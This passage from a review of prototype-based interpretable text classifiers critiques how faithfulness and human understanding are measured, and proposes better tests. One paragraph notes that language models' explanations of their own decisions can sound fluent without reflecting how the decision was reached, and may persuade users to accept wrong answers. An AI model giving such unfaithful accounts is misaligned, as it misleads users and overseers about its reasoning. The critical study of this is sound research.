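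Deletion also produces broken sentences unlike anything in the training data, and an encoder may react to the broken grammar rather than to the loss of those particular words. Deleting the same number of random words would show how much of the 52.90 points comes from that. The method is slow as well, as Fanconi and colleagues acknowledge. Choosing ten words from a 20-word review means trying 20 deletions, then 19, and so on down to 11, for a total of 155 altered reviews.

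### Pruning 200 prototypes to 14

ProtoryNet matches each sentence of a review only to its closest prototype, so a prototype that is never the closest can't affect any decision, even if its label is accurate. In a classifier of Amazon reviews, Hong and colleagues found that 92 of the 200 prototypes were never the closest to any sentence in a validation set. One prototype was the closest to more than 40% of the sentences.

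They then removed every prototype that matched fewer than 0.5% of the sentences, kept the encoder and the remaining prototypes fixed, and retrained the layers that follow. Only 14 prototypes remained, but accuracy was still 0.918. Across six datasets, 7 to 23 prototypes matched the accuracy of the original 200. Starting with 100 or 400 prototypes on the Amazon data gave a similar result.

Hong and colleagues suspect that one of their own losses left 92 of the 200 prototypes idle. This loss keeps the prototypes a minimum distance apart, so once a few cover the sentences, the rest have to move away from any real text. A program could still find the nearest training sentence for each idle prototype. Readers of a printed list of all 200 sentences could then mistake every sentence for a reason behind the classifier's decisions, though nearly half had played no part.

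The pruning also removed 94 prototypes that the classifier used only rarely, some of which may have had a clear meaning. Suppose one prototype in a restaurant classifier stood for food poisoning. After pruning, a sentence about food poisoning would match the closest remaining prototype, perhaps "Food was terrible", one of the 15 left in the Yelp model. The classifier would still label the review negative, but the explanation would no longer mention the poisoning. In a depression classifier, a rarely used prototype for suicidal thoughts could be the one that matters most to a clinician.

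Pruning can change decisions without changing accuracy, for example by correcting the predicted labels of 50 reviews and making 50 others wrong. Counting the reviews whose predicted label changes would be more informative than comparing accuracy.

In ProtoryNet, a prototype's influence also depends on its position, so no single number can describe how much it matters. A recurrent network processes the matched prototypes in order and makes the final decision. One reviewer writes "I used to LOVE this place", which ProtoryNet matches to the prototype "I love this place", with a sentiment score of 0.972 out of 1. The review then complains about the service, and ProtoryNet classifies it as negative. When Hong and colleagues replaced the recurrent network with a simple average of the sentiment scores, accuracy on Yelp fell from 0.962 to 0.802.

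*ProtoSemImage* (2026) describes a document classifier whose prototypes are images and tests the role of order in its decisions. Scrambling the order lowered accuracy by 43.0 percentage points on one benchmark. Replacing the prototype comparison with an ordinary output layer raised accuracy to 62.1%, about level with standard sequence models, so the classifier had evidently been losing accuracy in that comparison.

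### Weights and attention in ProtoDep

Mahdavinejad and colleagues judge the importance of ProtoDep's symptoms by the size of their weights in its final layer. Fatigue and loss of interest have the largest weights, while sleep disturbance and poor concentration have smaller ones. The researchers say this ranking resembles the expert judgment reported by Yazdavar and colleagues. They suggest that sleep and concentration have smaller weights because tweets express them ambiguously. Someone who writes "lost in my own mind", for example, may have trouble concentrating without using any of the usual keywords.

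The weights' resemblance to expert judgment makes them plausible, but a symptom with a large weight can still have little influence on the decision. Its influence also depends on how much its score varies between users. Suppose fatigue has a weight of 3.0 but its score typically varies by only 0.01 between users, while sleep has a weight of 1.0 and its score varies by 0.06. Fatigue then typically moves the result by 0.03 and sleep by 0.06. Such small variations are likely in ProtoDep because it averages each symptom score over as many as 200 tweets. The published chart also shows the weights as absolute values, so readers can't tell whether a symptom counts towards depression or against it.

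Overlapping symptoms make individual weights even less informative. If each user's fatigue score equaled their sleep score, the weights 3 and 0 would give the same decisions as 1.5 and 1.5, or 10 and −7, because each pair adds three times the shared score. Real scores would not match this closely, but the two mood symptoms resembled the others in the lexicon comparison, so some of ProtoDep's weights may be partly interchangeable.

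The final weights also don't reflect any influence that the symptoms have through the user vector.

A removal test would cover both routes. It would replace the fatigue similarities with their average everywhere they enter the trained network, without retraining, and measure how much each test user's probability changes. Researchers would repeat this for each symptom, then for all nine together in case the symptoms carry overlapping information. Mahdavinejad and colleagues report no such test, so it remains unclear whether fatigue influences ProtoDep more than sleep does.

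They did examine the tweets with the highest attention weights in ProtoDep. In both ProtoDep and HAN, they found no statistically significant association between those tweets and the ones crucial for a correct classification. They give no figures, and the lack of a significant result doesn't prove that there is no association. But the finding is a useful warning, because if attention doesn't identify the tweets that matter, the habit of sharing tragic news that Han and colleagues saw in one user's tweets may have had little to do with the decision.

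One reason for the mismatch could be that an attention layer mixes information from many tweets. With two layers, a large weight in the second may fall on a vector that already contains information from other tweets. Deleting a tweet and rerunning the classifier avoids this problem.

### Explaining a separate language model

Wei, Fazli and Zhu (2026), in *Making Sense of LLM Decisions*, use prototypes to explain a language model that has none of its own. Two of them had also built ProtoLens. The paper's system, ProtoSurE, trains a small prototype classifier to imitate the language model's answers, whether or not they are correct. The classifier splits a text into sentences, compares each sentence with the prototypes and adds up the weighted similarities. When ProtoSurE embeds a sentence, it gives more weight to the words estimated to have influenced the language model.

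A reader can trace exactly how the model that imitates the language model reaches a decision. In the paper's example, a hotel review mentions a spotless room, helpful staff and a good breakfast. The sentence about the room has a similarity of 0.92 to a cleanliness prototype with a weight of 0.95, so it adds 0.87 to the positive score. The other two sentences add 0.70 and 0.45. These scores don't show whether the language model's own decision depended on the same features of the review.

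The basic requirement is agreement, the share of texts to which the imitation and the language model give the same label:

$$\text{agreement}=\frac{\text{texts with the same label from both}}{\text{all texts}}$$

Over four open language models and four datasets, agreement averaged 89.6%. The table gives the figures for three of the models.

| Language model | Film reviews | Hotel reviews | DBPedia | Consumer complaints |
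|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.5% | 98.4% | 91.0% | 83.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5% | 90.7% | 70.2% | 80.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.6% | 98.6% | 94.7% | 87.0% |

At 89.6%, about one explanation in ten is for a decision that the language model didn't make. At 70.2%, it is three in ten.

Two classifiers can also agree often without sharing any reasoning. Suppose each labels 95% of reviews correctly and they make their mistakes independently. With two possible labels, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong, which is 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the time. A prototype classifier trained on the true labels would be a good baseline, because it shows how much agreement comes from both models doing the task well.

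Wei and colleagues recognise that agreement isn't enough, so they also delete sentences and see how the language model responds. Removing a prototype from the imitation would prove nothing about the language model, but a shortened text can be given to both. ProtoSurE had the best average on every deletion measure, ahead of four established methods that score the importance of words. But deleting the sentence it ranked highest changed the language model's decision in only 18.6% of cases.

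This may be because reviews are repetitive. In the hotel example, the positive score is 2.02 and the negative score is 0.45, so removing the sentence about the room would still leave a positive score of 1.15. In a test with GPT-4o-mini on hotel reviews, comprehensiveness was 0.005, which was the best result of the four methods compared but too close to zero to show that the explanation identified the reasons for the language model's decisions.

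### A zero that counts as "not zero"

A prototype can even affect decisions in the opposite direction from the one its appearance suggests. *Interpretable Deep Prototype-Based Neural Networks* (García-Cuesta, Manrique and Ionescu, 2025) reports such a case. All its experiments used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, so they do not show how often this happens with text.

The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish zeros from all other digits, and it was right 99.83% of the time. One of its four prototypes decodes to a clear picture of a 0, and the twelve test images closest to it are all zeros that the classifier labels correctly. But when the researchers converted the prototype's weights into shares for the two classes, 66% went to "other digits". Someone who saw only the picture and the nearest images would have misunderstood the prototype's role.

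In a related experiment with all ten digits, they replaced the learned prototypes with random vectors and kept them fixed while training the rest of the network. Accuracy was comparable, and the decoded prototypes were still sharp pictures. Training had apparently fitted the encoder and decoder to the random points. Clear pictures are therefore poor evidence that training has found meaningful prototypes. Something similar could happen in a text classifier that trains its encoder, since Hong and colleagues note that fine-tuning can move sentences towards the prototypes. With a fixed encoder, random vectors would probably lie far from any text, and measuring the distance would show this.

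The July 2025 preprint of *Interpretable Deep Prototype-Based Neural Networks* called the problem "inherent to the architecture itself". The version published in September calls it "potentially intrinsic", which is more appropriate for experiments on one set of simple images. The example of the misleading zero also relies on weights, which can mislead when prototypes overlap, as the weights of 10 and −7 did in the example with fatigue and sleep. Replacing the zero prototype's distances with their average would show whether it pushes images towards "other digits" when the remaining prototypes are taken into account.

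García-Cuesta and colleagues suggest training constraints that make a prototype's role match its appearance, and tools that check for contradictions after training. Some text classifiers already have such constraints. For example, Proto-lm assigns every prototype to a class before training, and ProSeNet forbids negative weights.

A summary score for the whole weight matrix is not enough to find contradictions. The researchers' score measures how decisively the prototypes favour one class over the others, so a prototype that gives 66% to the wrong class scores the same as one that gives 66% to the right class. To find contradictions, an auditor has to check each prototype separately, comparing the labels of its nearest texts with the direction in which removing it moves the prediction. That would be laborious for 200 prototypes but feasible for the 14 that remained in ProtoryNet.

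## What human readers make of the prototypes

When an auditor reads a prototype's nearest texts, another reader might see a different theme or none at all, so researchers also run studies with groups of readers. They ask readers whether a prototype's texts share a theme, or which text doesn't belong. They also test whether the prototypes help readers predict the classifier's decision or make a better one themselves.

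Asking people to judge a prototype's theme or spot the example that doesn't belong tests whether the prototype has a meaning they recognise, while asking them to predict or improve decisions tests whether the explanation is useful. A prototype can pass one kind of test and fail the other. If a classifier explains a negative verdict with five angry reviews about unrelated things, readers can predict "negative" from the tone even if they find no common theme. Five reviews about parking have an obvious theme, but it may not help anyone decide whether a sixth review is favourable.

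### Asking whether examples share a theme

The simplest method is to ask directly, as *Tell me why* (2025) did for an image classifier. For each prototype, the researchers drew 50 random images in which it had influenced the prediction and checked how many fitted a single category. The average was 86%, and 17 prototypes reached 100%. One of those 17 responded to birds' breasts. A prototype outside that group fitted "human" in 82% of its images.

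Showing people a random sample of all the examples a prototype influenced is a stricter test than showing them its closest matches, because the closest matches are the most likely to look alike. Researchers could test text classifiers the same way.

Direct questions have a weakness, because people readily find themes. Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators found patterns even in some sets of random sentences. *Overlooked and Underutilized* (2026), a position paper on explaining classifiers for tables of data, argues that prototypes suit people because we naturally judge a case by its resemblance to a mental stereotype. That may be why readers like prototype explanations, but the same habit can make them see resemblances that played no part in the decision. A reader who knows that a prototype is called "fatigue" will probably find fatigue in "Monday again". Readers should therefore name the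 theme before they see the label, and some of the sets should be random.

### Finding the intruder

*Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Gerrish and colleagues, 2009) introduced a test for topic models, like the one Yazdavar and colleagues built from their lexicon, that doesn't rely on readers' willingness to report a theme. A reader sees five of a topic's most typical words mixed with an intruder, a word that is rare in that topic but common in another, and tries to pick out the intruder. If the topic makes sense, the intruder is easy to spot, like "keyboard" in the invented list "menu", "waiter", "dessert", "chef", "table" and "keyboard". *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (2026) notes that readers tend to pick at random when a topic is hard to interpret.

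A topic's score is the share of readers who find the intruder. According to *Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers* (2019), these studies found that topics were less coherent in models that fitted the data better, so in topic models too, better prediction can come with less meaningful topics.

The test also works with whole texts. In *Unsupervised Topic Discovery in User Comments* (2021), people saw two tweets from one topic and one from another. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), annotators saw five summaries of conversations from one topic and one from another, and they found the intruder between 93.3% and 97.6% of the time in three sets of topics. Summaries are tidier than raw tweets, so an intruder would probably be harder to find among a prototype's neighbours.

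For a ProtoDep prototype, a reader would see the five nearest tweets and one intruder in random order. Someone who guesses has a 1 in 6 chance of being right. If $n$ readers guess independently, the probability that at least $k$ of them are right is

$$P(X\ge k)=\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}\left(\frac16\right)^i\left(\frac56\right)^{n-i}$$

If 20 readers guessed, about 3.3 would be right on average. At least seven would be right about 4% of the time, and at least eight about 1% of the time. If a prototype passed when at least seven readers were right, about two of ProtoDep's 63 symptom prototypes would pass even if all of them were meaningless.

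But the answers are not independent if all 20 readers see the same six tweets. In a set without a theme, one tweet may stand out because it is the only one in capitals. One time in six, that tweet will be the intruder, and nearly everyone will get it right. A meaningless prototype could therefore pass far more than 4% of the time. Giving each reader a different selection from, say, the 30 nearest tweets would reduce this problem.

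The choice of intruder also matters. A tweet about football stands out among five tweets about exhaustion, but it would stand out just as clearly among five tweets that shared only a general unhappiness. A better intruder for the fatigue prototype would be "Wide awake at 4am again", taken from the neighbours of a sleep prototype. It should match the other tweets in length and date so that readers can't use either to pick it out.

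If readers find the intruder more often than chance, the other texts share something readers can see. This doesn't show that the similarity comes from training, so the neighbours of random points should be tested the same way for comparison. It also doesn't confirm the prototype's label. Readers could easily find a tweet about work among five about late-night parties, even if the prototype were labelled "sleep disturbance". *Unsupervised Topic Discovery in User Comments* handles naming in a separate step, in which two people independently interpret ten random tweets from each topic.

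If readers can't see what a prototype's neighbours have in common, the result is also ambiguous, because they may have looked for the wrong kind of similarity. For example, the neighbours of one ProSeNet prototype all turn from praise to complaint, which readers looking for a common subject could miss.

### Testing against chance with images

*ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz et al., 2026) explains an existing image classifier by generating pictures that strongly activate particular parts of it. The researchers showed people an image with alternative sets of these pictures and asked which set best explained the prediction. On ImageNet, a large collection of images of everyday objects and animals, 73% of answers were right. The researchers report a probability of about 3 in 100,000 that random choice would do so well. Accuracy was lower for bird species, which look much alike.

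The paper doesn't give the chance rate, but it describes two types of explanation in this task, which suggests 50%. People judged only three images from each collection, so the small probability is weak evidence of how they would do with other images. It also doesn't show that ProDG's explanations are clearer than those of two older methods, for which the paper lists 57% and 59%. The standard deviation for the 59% is 0.15. Individual right-or-wrong answers would give about 0.49, so the researchers must have calculated it differently.

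In another task, people ranked the three methods by how well each reflected the decision. The average ranks were 1.85 for ProDG, 1.95 for one older method and 2.20 for the other. Borycki and colleagues describe the 0.10 gap between ProDG and the first older method as significant, but the 0.35 gap between ProDG and the second as not significant. These claims can't both be right when the same threshold applies to every gap.

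A text version could show readers a review and two lists of example texts, one from the prototypes that contributed most to the decision and one from other prototypes for the same class. If the lists came from different classes, readers could choose between them by tone alone.

### Recognising propaganda with PROTOTEX

In 2022, Das and colleagues tested whether PROTOTEX's explanations helped people recognise propaganda. They collected 540 responses from workers in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, but didn't report how many people took part. The test used 20 sentences from news articles. PROTOTEX had misclassified half of them, and the researchers told participants this to discourage blind trust in the model.

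One group of participants saw only the sentence, and a second also saw five random training sentences. A third group saw the training sentences nearest to the five most influential prototypes, and a fourth saw these along with the model's prediction. Participants who saw only the sentence were right 59% of the time. Accuracy fell to 44% with random examples, evidently because the irrelevant sentences distracted people.

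The researchers then selected sets of responses in which the model was right at different rates, to see how its accuracy affected the result. The table compares the group that saw both examples and predictions with a person who copied every prediction.

| Model's accuracy | Participants who saw examples and predictions | Copying the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 26% | 0% |
| 75% | 67% | 75% |
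| 100% | 84% | 100% |

Das and colleagues conclude that explanations can help if the model is accurate enough. When the model was always right, the group that saw only the examples and the group that also saw the prediction both did better than the unaided group. When it was always wrong, both did worse, and accuracy with the examples alone fell to 38%. But no group saw the prediction without examples, so the rise from 59% to 84% in the group that saw both could have come entirely from people following correct predictions. When the model was right 75% of the time, participants did worse than they would have by copying its predictions.

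Over all 20 sentences, where the model was right half the time, people who saw prototype examples were less accurate than people who had no help. PROTOTEX is usually more accurate than that, so this result doesn't fairly represent normal use. Its F1 scores of 0.85 and 0.64 for the two classes imply an accuracy of about 79%, which makes the 75% row the most realistic. In that row, people who saw the examples were eight percentage points more accurate than the unaided group.

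The paper gives no confidence intervals. If the 540 responses were divided equally among the four groups, each group had 135, and the 59% has a margin of error of about eight points. The eight-point gain from 59% to 67% could then easily be chance, although the fall to 26% and the rise to 84% are too large for that. An 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 59% to 67% would require about 570 independent answers per group. The minimum sample of 70 that Das and colleagues say they far exceeded is too small for an effect of this size.

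Part of the difference between 26% and 84% may come from the sentences themselves. The sentences the model misclassified were probably harder for people too, and the paper gives only one accuracy figure for unaided readers, covering all 20 sentences. Comparing the groups on the same sentences would show how much of the difference comes from the sentences.

In a second task, participants tried to predict the model's decision from five examples:

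| Examples shown | Right | Could not say | Right among those who gave a prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the prototypes | 50% | 8% | 54% |
| Random | 43.3% | 23.3% | 56% |

The last column follows from the other two. Das and colleagues interpret the higher share of correct answers as better understanding of the model. But among participants who gave a prediction, those with random examples did at least as well. The prototype examples seem to have made people more willing to answer without making their answers more accurate. Participants also predicted correctly more often when the model was right (57%) than when it was wrong (43%), perhaps because some judged the sentence for themselves and assumed the model agreed.

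### Comparing ProtoryNet with ProSeNet

Hong and colleagues surveyed 111 people to compare ProtoryNet with ProSeNet. Sixty-nine were technical users from the researchers' institution, with at least a master's degree and advanced knowledge of this kind of network. The other 42 were non-technical users from Mechanical Turk.

In the first task, participants chose the best prototype for a text from four options: the classifier's match, two random prototypes and "None of the above". Each classifier had ten questions. Participants agreed with ProtoryNet's choice more often than with ProSeNet's, and the difference was significant in a t-test for both technical and non-technical users. The paper shows the scores only in a chart, so the size of the difference is hard to judge.

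This task tests whether people see the resemblance that the classifier relies on. But when the two alternatives are random, people may be able to find the answer from tone alone. For example, "I love this place" is easy to rule out for a complaint about a waiter. Prototypes for other kinds of complaint would be harder to rule out.

Participants also rated ProtoryNet's prototypes as easier to choose. ProtoryNet matches single sentences, while ProSeNet matches whole reviews, so some of this advantage comes from having less to read. Shorter text helps users, but it doesn't show that ProtoryNet learned more meaningful prototypes. Using ProSeNet on single sentences would help separate the effect of length from that of meaning.

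In the last task, Hong and colleagues assigned each participant to one classifier, showed them three wrong predictions and asked them to identify the prototype responsible. Participants were generally more accurate with ProtoryNet, but the difference wasn't significant for non-technical users. The researchers had decided the correct answers among themselves, although they say most participants agreed with them.

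The published survey example may have been unfair to ProSeNet. A customer complains that a car has more problems after an $800 repair, and both classifiers wrongly label the review positive. ProtoryNet matched "Unbelievable!" to the mildly positive "but eh", which makes the mistake easy to find. ProSeNet's three prototypes are about a supermarket, a Starbucks and fried chicken. One adds about 0.57 to the positive side and the other two add about 0.86 to the negative side, which would make the prediction negative. The fried-chicken review is full of praise but counts as negative. Either the survey left out prototypes that affected the result or one of the labels is wrong, and participants could not have worked out which.

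### Claims about readers in newer classifiers

Two recent papers on text prototypes make claims about human understanding without testing readers. Wei and colleagues say people can understand ProtoSurE's explanations, and support this with case studies such as the hotel review about a spotless room. The labels "Clean", "Service" and "Food" make that example easy to follow, but the researchers chose it, so it can't show how clear a typical prototype is.

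ProtoSurE can also have too many prototypes for anyone to read. Wei and colleagues tried between 10 and 4,000, and most of their measures of faithfulness improved as the number grew. Asking 20 readers an intruder question about each of 4,000 prototypes would require 80,000 answers. Testing a random sample of 100 would require only 2,000 answers and still give a good estimate of how many prototypes have a recognisable theme.

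*ProtoSiTex* describes its explanations as "human-aligned", but its ten trained annotators only labelled the hotel reviews. Their agreement was high, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.85 (1 would be perfect agreement). This makes the labels more reliable, but it does not measure whether people understand the prototypes.

ProtoSiTex describes a prototype by having the language model Gemini summarise the theme shared by the prototype's nearest phrases. A language model asked for a theme may well supply one even if the phrases have little in common. Researchers could check this by including random sets of phrases and letting Gemini answer "no common theme". They could then ask readers to match each summary to the right set of phrases.

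A new study of usefulness should also include the explanations that language models generate for their own decisions, since many users can now get these. Wei and colleagues point out that such explanations can be fluent without reflecting how the model reached its decision. The explanations might therefore be even more effective than prototypes at persuading people to accept a wrong decision.

### Measuring persuasion

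Readers can prefer an explanation for reasons unrelated to whether it improves their judgement. In *ProtoSSL* (2026), a study of classifiers for heart recordings, evaluators preferred the prototypes of a classifier that was slightly less accurate than the alternative. The evaluators saw only cases that both classifiers got right. This kept differences in accuracy from affecting the ratings, but also excluded the cases where a convincing explanation could mislead someone.

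A study of whether prototypes persuade readers should include wrong predictions as well as right ones. Participants could judge a text unaided, then judge it again after seeing the model's prediction, either with or without prototypes. Suppose that when the model is wrong, 20% of people abandon a correct answer after seeing only the prediction, and 35% do so when they also see prototypes. The prototypes would then be making the model's errors more persuasive. This harm might not show up in average accuracy if the prototypes also helped more people correct their own mistakes when the model was right, so the study should report the rate of abandoned correct answers and the rate of corrected mistakes separately.

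### What clinicians could add to ProtoDep

In Hong and colleagues' survey, technical and non-technical users were about equally good at choosing prototypes for restaurant reviews. This is unsurprising, since most people are familiar with restaurants. It is harder to tell whether a tweet expresses fatigue or loss of interest, and crowd workers can agree on an answer that a clinician would reject.

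In *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025), a radiologist rated the prototypes of a classifier for benign and malignant images, scoring each from one to five for how specific it was to its class. About 88% of the malignant prototypes were acceptable, but only 50% of the benign ones were. Benign cases may be harder to represent because they are partly defined by the absence of warning signs, much as ProtoDep's non-depressed users share only the absence of a word. The study shows that an expert can find weaknesses in particular classes, but with only one rater, it can't show whether other radiologists would agree.

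Mahdavinejad and colleagues report no clinical validation of ProtoDep. Psychologists vetted the lexicon, but that isn't the same as clinicians judging the trained prototypes. The accuracy figures aren't a clinical test either, because the user labels come from what people wrote about their own diagnoses.

To test the prototypes' meaning, several clinicians could independently read the ten tweets nearest to each of the 63 symptom prototypes, mixed with tweets near random points. Without seeing ProtoDep's labels, they would assign each tweet to one or more PHQ-9 symptoms, or to none. At ten seconds per tweet, the 630 prototype tweets would take each clinician less than two hours. The clinicians' agreement with one another would show how clearly the tweets express symptoms, which would help in deciding how much disagreement with ProtoDep to tolerate.

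Testing usefulness would take much longer. *Tell me why* says that a clinical evaluation of its image classifier would need a complex user study that accounted for how clinicians work. For ProtoDep, researchers could recruit people who agreed to share their tweets, complete the PHQ-9 and have a diagnostic interview. Clinicians would assess each person's tweets with no help, with ProtoDep's prediction, or with the prediction and its symptom explanation. Comparing their assessments with the interview diagnoses would show whether the explanations reduced missed cases and false alarms. If the tweets came from the two weeks the PHQ-9 covers, researchers could also use its answers to check ProtoDep's symptom scores. For example, people who reported trouble sleeping should have higher ProtoDep scores for sleep problems than equally depressed people who slept well.
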